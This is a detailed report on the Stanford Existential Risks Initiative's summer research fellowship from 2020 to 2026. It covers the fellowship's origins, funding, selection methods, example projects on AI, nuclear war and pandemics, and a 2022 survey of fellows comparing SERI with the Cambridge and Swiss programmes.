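# The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's summer research fellowship, 2020 to 2026

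## What the fellowship is and how each summer was run

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) runs a summer research fellowship that pays students to work full time for ten weeks on a research project about threats to human civilisation. A mentor (a professor, postdoctoral researcher or industry expert) advises each fellow, usually once a week. The fellowship also includes talks, discussion groups and social events, since SERI wants to build a community of researchers as well as produce research. The first fellows started in June 2020, and SERI took applications for the most recent edition in spring 2026.

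An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Stephen Luby, the Stanford epidemiologist who co-directs the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), described such a collapse as the loss of all science and art, with most survivors unable to read and no hope of recovery. COVID-19, then a few months old, fell far short of that. The definition in SERI's advice to applicants, *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*, also includes anything that would lastingly diminish humanity's potential. The term "global catastrophic risk" also covers worldwide disasters that people could recover from, but SERI has often used the two terms interchangeably. In the 2026 call for applications, which CISAC published,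 both mean any risk that could cause civilisation to collapse. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, AI and extreme climate change.

SERI grew out of a course. In the summer of 2017 Luby wrote to Paul Edwards, a newly hired Stanford scholar of climate change and of computing in nuclear war, and proposed that they teach a class on human extinction. Edwards agreed within half an hour. They first taught THINK 65, "Preventing Human Extinction", in spring 2019, and about 100 students took it the following year. Meanwhile Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a master's student in computer science, was president of Stanford's student group for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Luby recalled hearing from someone in the group, "maybe Kuhan", and from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with roots in the same movement. The teachers, the students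 and several Stanford programmes launched SERI on 15 May 2020. It is based at the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), part of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies.

Accounts differ on who founded SERI. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* credits Jeyapragasan and the student group. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors from a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, traces SERI to the course. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), Jeyapragasan writes that the students started it but could not have done so without the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy's support. That seems right for the fellowship in particular, where students did most of the organising, the professors gave it standing inside the university, and one outside funder paid for it.

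The programme has gone by several names. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) lists the first two summers in its archive as the "Undergraduate Research Fellowship", as in *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship*, but the organisers advertised the second as a "summer research internship". By 2022 it was the "SERI Summer Research Fellowship", and in 2025 the "SERI Summer Fellowship". People shorten the name to SRF or SURF. Stanford's School of Engineering has an unrelated summer programme also called SURF, so a search for "Stanford SURF" will often lead to the wrong one.

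| Summer | Dates | Place | Open to | Applications | Fellows | Stipend | Partner | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22 June to 28 August | Remote | Stanford students | "Scores" | 10 to 20 planned | $7,500 | None known | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Ten weeks | Remote | Applicants worldwide | Unknown | About 70 | Unknown | FHI researchers | $210,000 for stipends, through BERI |
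| 2022 | 13 June to 19 August | Berkeley and remote | Anyone, but in person only with the right to work in the US | About 325 | 33 | $7,500 | BERI | $400,000, through BERI |
| 2023 and 2024 | No record of an edition | | | | | | | |
| 2025 | Ten weeks | Unknown | Stanford students | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
| 2026 | 22 June to 28 August | Stanford campus | Stanford students | 164, perhaps over several years | Unknown | $8,000 | None known | Unknown |

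### 2020: a small programme for Stanford students

According to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), SERI's first initiative was to design the summer fellowship. SERI then consisted of around 20 undergraduates, including alumni of the course and members of the effective altruism group. Jeyapragasan led part of the work. The pandemic had begun a few months earlier, so the students ran the fellowship remotely.

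They planned to use Open Philanthropy's money for stipends of $7,500 for 10 to 20 undergraduate projects, a total of $75,000 to $150,000. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* records that the funder recommended a $250,000 grant in December 2019, five months before SERI's launch, so that Luby and Edwards could expand into student research and a speaker series. That grant was large enough to cover the stipends, though neither the funder nor the newspaper connects the two.

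SERI does not seem to have published how many fellows it took. The number of applicants is also unclear. The Stanford Daily reported that Jeyapragasan was "blown away" by scores of detailed applications, and that accepting all of them would have cost millions of dollars. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a million dollars would fund 133 students at $7,500 each. Either several hundred people applied or the cost estimate was imprecise. Students SERI could not fund could choose a part-time project or the speaker series, where mentors from the summer programme were due to talk.

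The social side mattered to the organisers from the start. Jeyapragasan wanted to put ambitious students into a full-time network of people and ideas. Amy Dunphy, an undergraduate who worked on the project, told the Stanford Daily that SERI was trying to build a community of people who cared about these problems and liked spending time together. That is hard to do over video calls, and the fellowship was remote again the next summer.

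### 2021: open to the world, with help from Oxford

SERI kept the ten-week remote format for its second summer but dropped the requirement that fellows be at Stanford. Jeyapragasan announced the change in April 2021 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. He extended the deadline to 21 April because SERI was holding its first conference the weekend before.

Jeyapragasan gave two reasons for opening the fellowship to people outside Stanford. First, SERI's activities had moved online during the pandemic, so including someone in another country took no more work than including a Stanford student, and the organisers saw a chance to offer nearly all of their programming to the effective altruism community worldwide. Second, students who cared about the long-term future had very few internships to apply for.

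The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre on existential risk that closed in 2024, did not run its own summer research fellowship in 2021. Its researchers and staff offered to help SERI run its programme instead, and FHI posted the call for applications on its website. Founders Pledge therefore described the internship as "co-hosted" with FHI researchers, which may overstate their role. Jeyapragasan wrote that he and student organisers ran it almost entirely on their own, and that one of them, Oliver, overhauled the onboarding process and ran much of the programme. Jeyapragasan estimated that SERI's organisers were running a large majority of the world's existential-risk internships that year, partly because FHI was unable to run one.

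The programme grew to about 70 people, at least three and a half times the size planned for 2020. Its budget is less clear. Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for stipends and sent the money to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles grants and spending for university research groups. At the 2020 rate of $7,500 per fellow, that would cover 28 fellows, and 70 would have required $525,000.

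The rest most likely came from a much larger grant, the $1,500,000 over two years that Open Philanthropy recommended for SERI itself in January 2021. Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, also lists the award in *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Open Philanthropy listed student fellowships first among the intended uses, ahead of research, career development, a speaker series and support for faculty. But SERI may equally have paid smaller stipends in 2021, or paid only some of the participants, and it has published no accounts that would show which. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the stipend grant to May 2021, while Open Philanthropy later dated it to March 2021. Either way, SERI had been promised the money before the summer.

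Other groups imitated the 2021 fellowship. Jeyapragasan credited SERI with inspiring an existential risk initiative at Cambridge and another on the way at Harvard and MIT, and wrote that putting everything online had helped create one new initiative with its own summer research programme.

### 2022: Berkeley, and smaller

Sage Bergerson announced the third edition on the EA Forum on 1 April 2022. The fellowship was now to be held in person in Berkeley, about forty miles from the Stanford campus. SERI gave no public reason for choosing Berkeley. The call invited work on AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change, and on building up the field itself. SERI mainly sought undergraduates and graduate students, but anyone could apply until 17 April.

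After the remote year, the fellowship met in person again, but SERI could not help with visas, so applicants without the right to work in the United States could only take part remotely. About 325 people applied and SERI took 33, roughly 10%. The organisers counted 12 fellows in person and 21 remote. They also gave a second split, 11 in person and 17 remote, which adds up to only 28. Some of their figures date from plans at the start of the summer, so the lower count may be an early one that nobody updated. On either count, more than 60% of the fellows were remote, although SERI had advertised the programme as in-person. The plan included one week, from 25 to 31 July, for everyone to be in the same place.

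Fellows received $7,500, as in 2020, and SERI paid for travel and accommodation for those who came to Berkeley. The money again went through BERI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records a grant of $400,000 in June 2022, the month the programme began, to match promising students with mentors in existential risk. Stipends for 33 fellows come to $247,500, which leaves just over $150,000 for housing, travel and other expenses. If the grant covered the whole programme and SERI spent all of it, the cost was about $12,000 per fellow. A future organiser could use that as a first estimate, but Open Philanthropy published no breakdown, and a different grant may have paid for staff time.

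SERI as a whole relied on Open Philanthropy as heavily as the fellowship did. Besides its grants for the fellowship and for student education, Open Philanthropy gave $630,000 for general support some time after January 2021. Its known grants to Stanford and BERI for this work total $2,990,000. Other donors gave far less. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum, two smaller grantmakers with similar aims, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, had given $125,000 and $60,000 respectively. There is no sign that either sum was for the fellowship. Founders Pledge tried to interest more donors, and pointed out that Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford and depended on grants and gifts for a salary. It acknowledged that any effect on students' careers would be slow to appear and hard to measure.

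### 2023 and 2024: no trace of a fellowship

There is no known call for applications, grant or list of fellows for the summers of 2023 and 2024, though SERI held a conference in each year. The website menu, as it appears on Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*, links to fellowship projects only from 2020 and 2021. This is weak evidence of a break, because the menu also omits the 2022 fellowship, which did take place. The lack of a call on the EA Forum is stronger evidence. SERI had advertised the fellowship there in 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 the Forum carried calls for SERI's conference and for MATS, the AI alignment training programme that had begun inside SERI. A fellowship open to outsiders would probably have been advertised there too. But SERI could have filled a small fellowship for Stanford students through campus mailing lists, which might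 have left no public trace.

### 2025 and 2026: back to Stanford students

When the fellowship reappeared, people outside Stanford could no longer apply. In its call for 2025, *SERI Summer Fellowship*, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) described the opportunity as "currently only open to Stanford students" and considered applications as they arrived until 15 April. SERI did not explain the restriction, and no one else seems to have done so publicly. Since the remote summer of 2021, FHI had closed, MATS had become a separate organisation, and the pandemic no longer kept students at home. Any of these changes, or money, might have played a part, but there is too little evidence to say which.

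In 2021 students anywhere with an internet connection could apply, and in 2022 students abroad could still apply for a remote place. The fellowship has been closed to students abroad since 2025. SERI also stopped advertising an outside partner and named no funder in either of the two recent calls.

CISAC published much fuller terms for 2026. Fellows receive $8,000 and must be on the Stanford campus full time, where they have a workspace in CISAC's building, Encina Hall. They attend weekly seminars with scholars of existential risk and finish with a poster and a presentation. The stipend is $500 (under 7%) higher than in 2020, but American consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over those six years, so it is worth less in real terms.

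CISAC opened the programme to all current Stanford students, undergraduate and graduate, who would still be students there the following year. This excluded graduating seniors unless they were staying for Stanford's combined bachelor's and master's degree. The list of eligible groups did not include doctoral students, so it is unclear whether they could apply. Applications closed on 20 March, interviews followed the spring break, and CISAC expected to make offers around 15 April.

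CISAC's call for the 2026 fellowship gave the dates as 22 June to 28 August 2025, but the year is almost certainly a slip. The rest of the text is plainly about 2026, when those dates fall on a Monday and a Friday and span exactly ten working weeks. In 2025 the programme would have begun on a Sunday. The call also includes a count of 164 "active" applications, in an administrative warning about what would happen if staff archived the listing. If all 164 were for 2026, a single university produced about half as many applicants as the fellowship drew in 2022, which would be a strong showing. But the wrong year suggests that somebody reused an older text, and if they also reused the online form, the count could include applications from earlier summers. CISAC has not said how many fellows it chose, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated in any case.

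The 2025 and 2026 calls also do not name the people who run the programme. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's undated staff list, *Our People*, still names Edwards as co-director of SERI, and CISAC's *Student Opportunities* includes the initiative among the centre's programmes for students. No public record shows whether students still do most of the organising, as they did in 2021.

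## How projects and fellows were chosen, and what the fellows studied

In its first two summers, SERI asked applicants to propose their own projects. By 2022 it selected fellows through short written answers and an interview, and most of them settled on a project afterwards. The two methods favour different kinds of applicant.

### Writing a proposal

In May 2020 The Stanford Daily reported that students had to find a mentor and write a project proposal to apply. But twelve days later the newspaper reported that applicants proposed risks they wanted to investigate, and SERI matched them with mentors who had experience in those fields. Perhaps SERI found mentors for applicants who had none. The difference matters for fairness, because a student who already works in a professor's lab can find a mentor far more easily than one who has just arrived at the university. Climate change was the most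 popular subject among the applications, ahead of nuclear policy and bioengineering.

SERI later wrote advice for applicants, probably for the 2021 round. SERI wanted a proposal of under 500 words with four parts: a research question, a method for answering it, an argument that the project would help reduce the risk of a global or existential catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts. Applicants could discuss their ideas with the organisers during office hours. The advice also contains five tests of a good project, each with an example of a proposal that passes and one that does less well.

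To fall within SERI's scope, a project had to help prevent an existential catastrophe. Work on climate change or AI did not automatically qualify, so SERI suggested that applicants focus on worst cases. It gave as a good example the question of what climate models imply about the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). Its bad example was a question about how climate change affects health in California, which is a serious public health issue but not a threat to civilisation.

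Fellows also had to be able to do the project well in ten weeks. SERI approved of a plan to look for ways to stop a crisis from escalating quickly by building toy models of crisis bargaining. These are simplified mathematical models of states negotiating under the threat of war. SERI thought asking which government policies would best reduce pandemic risk was too much for one summer. It preferred a narrow question studied in depth, and was rarely interested in a shallow overview of a problem that already had experts.

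Applicants had to know something about earlier research. In one good proposal, the applicant observed that existing forecasting tools do not give people quick feedback, and planned to create and test exercises that would. By contrast, several papers had already answered the question of which government institutions would better represent future generations. SERI did not expect a full literature review. It recommended starting with Wikipedia, the publication lists of research organisations and the abstracts of relevant papers, then using this reading to shape the question and the method.

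Applicants had to propose a specific method. In SERI's good example, the applicant wanted to use a database of the world's climate laws, record which laws from 1990 to 2020 referred to a target, and write a program to extract useful information. In the bad example, the applicant promised only to use their studies of economics. The good example is vague about what information would count as useful, but it makes the applicant's first steps clear.

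Lastly, the project needed a clear path to practical use. Applicants had to think about who would make better decisions because of the research, and how it would reach those people. SERI liked a proposal to write specifications for DNA screening, in which companies check orders for synthetic DNA to prevent people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. It saw no such path for a question about whether the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from each extra tonne of emissions, could justify the cost of cutting emissions faster.

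These examples are useful but not quite a fair comparison. Four of the five bad examples are standalone research questions, while four of the five good ones come from the body of a proposal, where the applicant had room to explain. A good argument might have justified the question about the social cost of carbon. SERI also gave no example of a well-stated doubt, although it required every applicant to include doubts.

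### The tests applied to one project

In 2021 one fellow or team worked on "Self-Enforcing Treaties Reduce Risk from Technology Races". SERI published only the title, so the following illustrates what a good proposal on this subject might contain.

A treaty is self-enforcing if every country does better by keeping it than by breaking it, so no outside power has to police it. A project on such treaties is within scope if they cover a technology that could cause a worldwide catastrophe, as advanced AI or engineered pathogens might, and if racing to develop it leads countries to neglect safety. In ten weeks, an applicant could build a simple model of two countries but could not write a history of arms control. The applicant would also need to know the existing research on arms races and explain what the new model adds.

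For the method, suppose each country gains *c* in every year that both keep the treaty. A country that breaks it gains *b* that year, but only *p* in each later year, because the treaty has collapsed and both countries are racing. Here *b* is larger than *c*, and *c* is larger than *p*. If a country values a gain next year at a fraction *d* of the same gain today, it will keep the treaty when

*c* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *b* + *dp* / (1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ (*b* − *c*) / (*b* − *p*).

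With *c* = 6, *b* = 10 and *p* = 2, the country keeps the treaty if *d* is at least 0.5. If *b*, the reward for breaking it, rises to 100, *d* must be at least 0.96, so only a very patient country would comply. In this model, treaties become harder to sustain as the value of winning the race rises.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a richer model of the same problem, in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range. There is no evidence that their paper came out of the fellowship, but it shows that the subject can be studied with a precise method and yield a result that is not obvious in advance.

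The hardest test for this project would be showing how its result could come to be used. Negotiators will not hear about a result on two imaginary countries unless someone tells them. The applicant would have to say who might use it, such as officials drafting an international agreement on AI, and how they would hear about it.

### Choosing people first

In 2022, SERI asked applicants for short written answers rather than a project proposal. A programme coordinator assessed these with a cause area manager, who was responsible for one field of risk, such as AI or biosecurity. The manager also interviewed applicants and matched those who got in with mentors. The matching varied a lot between fellows and only sometimes started from a project the fellow wanted to do. Nearly all the SERI fellows who answered a survey that summer credited themselves with less than half of the idea for their project.

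The two most recent editions may work similarly. For 2025 SERI asked applicants to complete a form, and for 2026 CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* lists an interview as well. In both years mentors were to help design the projects, so a fellow's project could presumably still change after admission. Neither call makes clear whether the form includes a proposal.

A proposal's main advantage is that it shows how an applicant thinks about research. Someone who can explain in 500 words why a question matters and how to answer it has already done a small part of the job. Fellows can also start work in the first week, which is valuable in a ten-week fellowship. But a proposal favours people who already know the field or have a professor to help them. It may also reward good advice more than ability, and a strong researcher who picks a poor first topic could be turned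 away. SERI's office hours and reading lists would have helped, but only applicants who found time to use them.

Short answers make it easier for newcomers to apply, and they save the organisers work. If each of the roughly 325 applicants in 2022 had sent a 500-word proposal, the assessors would have had to read about 160,000 words. But short answers reveal less about research ability, so more depends on the interview. SERI also relied heavily on the cause area managers. A manager who misjudged an applicant on paper might repeat the mistake in the interview, and a manager with few contacts in some part of the field would struggle to find a suitable mentor. Fellows who arrived without a settled project could lose part of the summer choosing one.

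Two similar programmes used intermediate designs that year. The Cambridge initiative (CERI) set an essay that took about two hours, had two people assess each one blind, and then held interviews. The Swiss initiative (CHERI) let applicants submit either a one-page project or five possible research questions, followed by an interview and a questionnaire about their reasoning. Asking for five questions seems a good compromise, because it tests whether applicants can recognise an important problem without making them plan a whole project. But CHERI had only about 80 applicants, and this approach would take longer at SERI's size. None of the three programmes seems to have published a comparison of applicants' scores with the quality of their later research, so there is little evidence about which method picks better fellows.

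### What the fellows studied

Only two projects from the summer of 2020 are recorded outside SERI's own archive. In 2021, Founders Pledge mentioned a study of the "nuclear hotline" and a project to forecast the speed of "AI takeoff". A nuclear hotline is a direct line that lets the leaders of nuclear powers talk during a crisis. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff would leave people little time to correct mistakes. Founders Pledge did not name the fellows or their mentors, or report the projects' findings.

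SERI published a list of nine featured projects for 2021, when the programme had about 70 people. The list doesn't include authors, mentors or cause areas, so the grouping below is based on the titles.

| Cause area | Featured projects, 2021 |
|---|---|
| AI | Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning; Learning to Give Advice from User Feedback in the Wild; China's National-Team Approach to AI Policy Making |
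| Technology races, probably including AI | Self-Enforcing Treaties Reduce Risk from Technology Races |
| Biosecurity | Modelling a global outbreak of H5N1 bird flu that can spread between people; Biosafety and Biosecurity of Engineered Microbial Consortia |
| Nuclear war and its aftermath | South-Asian Nuclear Risk; Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios |
| Environment | Novel Ecosystems |

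Climate change dominated the applications in 2020, but no project featured a year later had it in the title. This may be partly because SERI had opened the fellowship to the effective altruism community worldwide, which pays a lot of attention to AI and pandemics. Its advice on worst cases would also have ruled out many ordinary climate projects. But this compares applications with accepted projects, and the featured projects may not represent those of the other 60 or so fellows.

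Some titles do not fit the five tests well. "Novel Ecosystems: The New Normal and Management Approaches" sounds like an overview of ecosystems that humans have altered, with no obvious link to the collapse of civilisation. The fellow may have made that link in the proposal, or SERI may have applied its tests less strictly than the advice suggests.

#### Learning what people want from what they do

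*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) is the paper most clearly linked to a featured project. Its title matches the one on SERI's list, and in the acknowledgements Bergerson thanks SERI and BERI for their support and Tamay Besiroglu for his mentorship. Bergerson finished the paper in early September 2021 and later announced the 2022 fellowship.

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to act in ways that earn a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers what people are trying to achieve from how they behave. This could help a machine learn human goals that are hard to write down, but the system can infer the wrong goals if it doesn't account for people's mistakes. For example, a system that treats a chess beginner's moves as perfect play will infer that a beginner who loses their queen wanted to lose it.

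Some mistakes are systematic rather than random, which Bergerson illustrates with the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so a person who maximised expected utility would not switch.

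Bergerson reviewed how existing methods deal with such behaviour when several people interact, and ran no new experiments. The most common approach, based on the principle of maximum entropy, assumes that the probability of a course of action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. An action worth 2 is then about 2.7 times as likely as an action worth 1, so the more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is. This handles random errors fairly well, but the calculation has to cover every possible course of action, which limits it to small problems.

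Interaction adds another difficulty, because each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Early methods assumed that people reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Bergerson considered this unrealistic, since finding such an equilibrium can require enormous computation and accurate beliefs about everyone else. One alternative is a correlated equilibrium, in which people can coordinate their choices. For example, when a traffic light is green for one driver and red for the other, neither gains by disobeying it. Computers can also find a correlated equilibrium much more efficiently than a Nash equilibrium.

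Bergerson concluded that more flexible alternatives to the Nash equilibrium fit human behaviour better, but the evidence was mixed. In two small grid games, a method based on correlated equilibrium and one based on Nash equilibrium both recovered the true rewards almost perfectly. The evidence was stronger for another method, which assumes that people usually but not always choose the better option. In a navigation task, its inferred rewards had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true ones, compared with 0.79 for a competing method. In a competitive game, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.54. Bergerson suggested combining flexible equilibria with methods that update as people respond to each other, and called for tests in more complicated environments.

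Bergerson's review is focused enough to be realistic for a ten-week project, and it ends with specific suggestions for other researchers. It does less well on SERI's requirement that a project have a clear path to use, because it explains why machines should understand imperfect human behaviour but does not connect this to preventing a catastrophe.

#### Eating after a nuclear war

*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham, García Martínez and colleagues, 2022) has exactly the same full title as another project on SERI's list, so it very likely came from the fellowship, although it is unclear which of the six authors took part. All or most of them worked with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

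They asked whether people could eat a balanced diet if soot from a nuclear war blocked much of the sunlight and most farming failed. They based the scenario on a climate model with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, and divided the aftermath into three periods of three to nine months. For each period they designed an optimistic and a pessimistic diet of 2,100 kilocalories a day, using foods that might be available. People would at first eat stored crops and slaughtered livestock, and later rely more on potatoes, seaweed, crops moved to warmer regions and protein from bacteria that feed on methane. The researchers then compared the nutrients in each diet with official recommendations.

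Pham and colleagues found that life-threatening deficiencies were avoidable, but that people could run short of vitamins D, E and K over time. The worst diet was the one for the first few months with no stored staple crops. Nearly half of its calories came from cattle, and it contained dangerously high protein and too little fibre and essential fat. This suggests that governments should manage their grain stocks carefully from the start. Supplements could fill some of the gaps, though manufacturers usually make vitamin D from sheep's wool, which might also become scarce.

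These results show that a balanced diet is technically possible, not that everyone would get one. The researchers assumed that countries would keep trading and cooperating, and that most industry would survive. They also used the needs of an average adult, and 2,100 kilocalories would be too little for most men. The project still fits SERI's criteria well because it concerns a worst case, addresses a question that a small team can answer, and gives governments something they could prepare for.

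#### After 2021

SERI does not seem to have published a list of projects for any later summer. The menu on its *Doug Rosales* page already includes the 2026 symposium but links to no such list. For 2026, CISAC invited anything from technical research to policy and philosophy, but gave no examples of earlier work. Applicants therefore have few recent projects to compare their ideas with.

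## What fellows gained, according to the 2022 survey

SERI, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) and the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) all train new researchers in existential risk. In the summer of 2022, they asked their fellows the same questions in a joint survey known as JERIS. It seems to be the only published comparison of SERI's fellowship with similar programmes.

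The idea for the survey came from a conversation at an effective altruism conference in London between Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's founder, and someone who had been involved with CERI since 2021. Organisers from all three programmes suggested hypotheses and agreed on the questions. The person from CERI, who had helped design its application process but did not run its summer programme day to day, analysed the answers. This connection matters because CERI came out best on several measures.

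| Programme | Fellows | Applicants | Accepted | Length | How fellows worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | 33 | About 325 | 10% | 10 weeks | 12 in Berkeley, 21 remote |
| CHERI | 21 | About 80 | 26% | 8 weeks | Mostly remote, with a week together at the start and a weekend at the end |
| CERI | 24 | About 650 | 4% | 10 weeks | Lived in a Cambridge college and shared an office |

### Who answered

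Fellows received a questionnaire at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one and 20 answered all three. The last questionnaire, which matters most for judging results, had 50 responses (64%).

The organisers worried that fellows would not be candid if anyone could identify them, so each fellow created an anonymous code from personal details and entered it on each questionnaire. Some fellows could not reproduce their code later, and two pairs created identical codes, so the analyst had to discard four sets of answers. The analyst could match only 25 of the 50 final responses to a first questionnaire, and 29 to a middle one. Any claim about how individual fellows changed over the summer therefore depends on about a third of the fellows.

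Unhappy fellows may also have been less willing to fill in a third form. The fellows who responded rated their enjoyment at between 8 and 9 out of 10 on average. If their average was 8.5 and the 28 missing fellows would have averaged 6, the average for all 78 would be 7.6, which is still good but much less impressive.

### Commitment to a career in existential risk

At the start and end of the summer, fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average began near 0.8 and did not measurably rise.

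The analyst suggested that this might be a ceiling effect, since people who start at 0.8 cannot go much higher. That is part of the explanation, but the average could still have reached 0.9. The small sample may matter as much. If the changes in fellows' answers over the summer had a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error on the average change for 25 fellows would be about 0.06, so the survey could easily have missed a real rise from 0.80 to 0.85. Across 78 fellows, a rise of that size would mean about four more people in the field, which a funder might consider well worth the money.

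CHERI's fellows began about one standard deviation below the others, and their answers changed more. Four of them became much less likely to pursue such a career, but the largest increase was also at CHERI. The analyst wondered whether CHERI had too few applicants to find committed people, recruited from less committed parts of the effective altruism movement, or gave commitment less weight when choosing fellows. Nederlof replied that CHERI had deliberately chosen some applicants who knew little about existential risk, most of whom had heard of the programme through Swiss university newsletters. She saw them as riskier choices with more potential benefit, because a committed applicant would be more likely to find a similar opportunity elsewhere. On this view, the four large drops do not count against the programme, since a student who discovers in only eight weeks that the work does not suit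 them has learned something useful.

The organiser of a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago reported much larger changes. The Chicago School of Existential Risk describes its fellowship as a full-time, in-person, 12-week programme for undergraduate and graduate students, focused on AI and biosecurity. In 2022 it advertised only to Chicago students, and about two-thirds of the fellows were new to the subject. The organiser saw a "dramatic" increase in how important these newcomers thought the work was and how much they knew about it. Many also wrote that they intended to work on existential risk, which they had not written at the start.

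The Chicago organiser gave no figures for these changes and had used a different questionnaire. Newcomers would almost certainly become more familiar with a subject after spending 12 weeks on it, so the change in career intentions is the more interesting result. Someone from CERI replied that CERI had more than 650 applicants for about 24 places and had probably selected more heavily for people who were already engaged. If that is right, SERI and CERI chose fellows whose career intentions they could not change much. A newcomer whose chance of entering the field rises from 10% to 30% is a bigger gain than a committed student whose chance rises from 80% to 85%, provided that both would do equally good work.

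The fellows' opinions about which risks matter most also changed little. AI was clearly their top risk at both the start and the end of the summer, while climate change ranked lower by the end. Fellows wrote their rankings in their own words, and the analyst merged similar answers. All the programmes organised their work around AI, biosecurity, nuclear war and climate change, and this may have influenced which risks the fellows thought to list.

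### What fellows would have done instead

A fellowship can be useful to people who are already committed if it gives them a better summer than they would otherwise have had. The first questionnaire therefore included a question about what fellows would have done if their programme had rejected them. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk, independent research or study, nothing related to their career, and a job in effective altruism outside existential risk. Several of those who planned independent research mentioned grants from a scheme funded by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022.

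These answers suggest that the programmes added a lot of research time to the field. But the fellows were guessing about a situation they never faced, and people who have just won a place may underestimate how hard they would have looked for another.

None of the three programmes surveyed the applicants it had rejected, so there is no control group and even the flat results are hard to interpret. The fellows might have stayed at 0.8 without a fellowship, or their enthusiasm might have faded, as students' enthusiasm often does. If it would have dropped to 0.7 over a summer in an ordinary office, keeping it at 0.8 was an achievement. SERI turned away nearly 300 people in 2022. Those who narrowly missed a place would have made a reasonable comparison group, and surveying them would have cost very little compared with the stipends.

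### Research skills and mentors

Fellows rated how comfortable they would feel taking on a significant research project, meaning one that lasts at least a year and requires them to come up with many of the ideas themselves. The average hardly changed, because many fellows became slightly more comfortable while a few became much less so. Those few may have found out how hard research is, and the analyst worried that some of them had struggled so much that they lost motivation or burned out.

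Fellows ranked learning to do research among the most valuable parts of the summer, along with meeting people and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs. They rated their gain in research skill at 5.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length.

A reader of the results asked how fellows could learn to do research without becoming more comfortable doing it, and suggested that most had been comfortable already. The analyst agreed that this was confusing and gave two broad explanations. Fellows may have improved without feeling more comfortable, because they now knew how difficult research was or had started out confident. Or they may not have improved much but wanted to believe that they had. In that case they must also have had a low opinion of academic internships, or have been guessing what internships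 were like without having done one.

The second explanation should be taken seriously, because 5.7 is barely above 5.5, the average that random answers on a scale from 1 to 10 would give. In every programme, fellows' comfort with entrepreneurial projects, such as starting an organisation or running a large event, also rose more than their comfort with research. Since the fellowships taught research, this looks more like young people's general growth in confidence over a summer. Both the analyst and the reader thought the next step was to ask the mentors whether their fellows had improved.

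Fellows rated their mentors well, and nearly all found them friendly. Ratings of mentors' usefulness fell into two clusters, which may mean that some fellows had much better mentors than others. But the organisers had labelled the lowest score "not very useful", wording the analyst regretted, so a fellow with a mildly disappointing mentor might have chosen it. SERI and CERI fellows gave more than their share of perfect scores for both usefulness and friendliness, and CHERI's averages were slightly lower.

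Most CERI fellows credited themselves with more than half of their project idea, unlike SERI's fellows, who had applied without a proposal. Relying on others for a topic may suit beginners, because they can start on a question that an expert thinks is worth answering. But researchers also need to be able to choose their own questions, and SERI's fellows got less practice at this.

Only a few fellows worked in teams. None of them thought they would have been more productive or had more fun alone, and many of those who worked alone would have liked a team. The analyst concluded that more fellows should work in teams. That seems worth trying, although the fellows in teams may already have wanted to work together.

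One CERI fellow's answers show why enjoyment is a poor measure of success. This fellow rated the programme 7 out of 10 for enjoyment but rated the gain in research skill at 1 out of 10. The fellow also reported losing 200 hours to organisational problems, which is half of a ten-week summer at 40 hours a week, though the analyst thought some people might have misread that question.

### Remote and in-person fellows

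The largest differences in the survey were between fellows who met in person and those who never did. By the end, fully remote fellows felt comfortable asking roughly 4 others in their programme for a career favour, such as an introduction or advice on an application, compared with roughly 10 for everyone else. They expected to stay in touch with about 2 others, compared with about 5 for the rest, and felt much less like part of a community.

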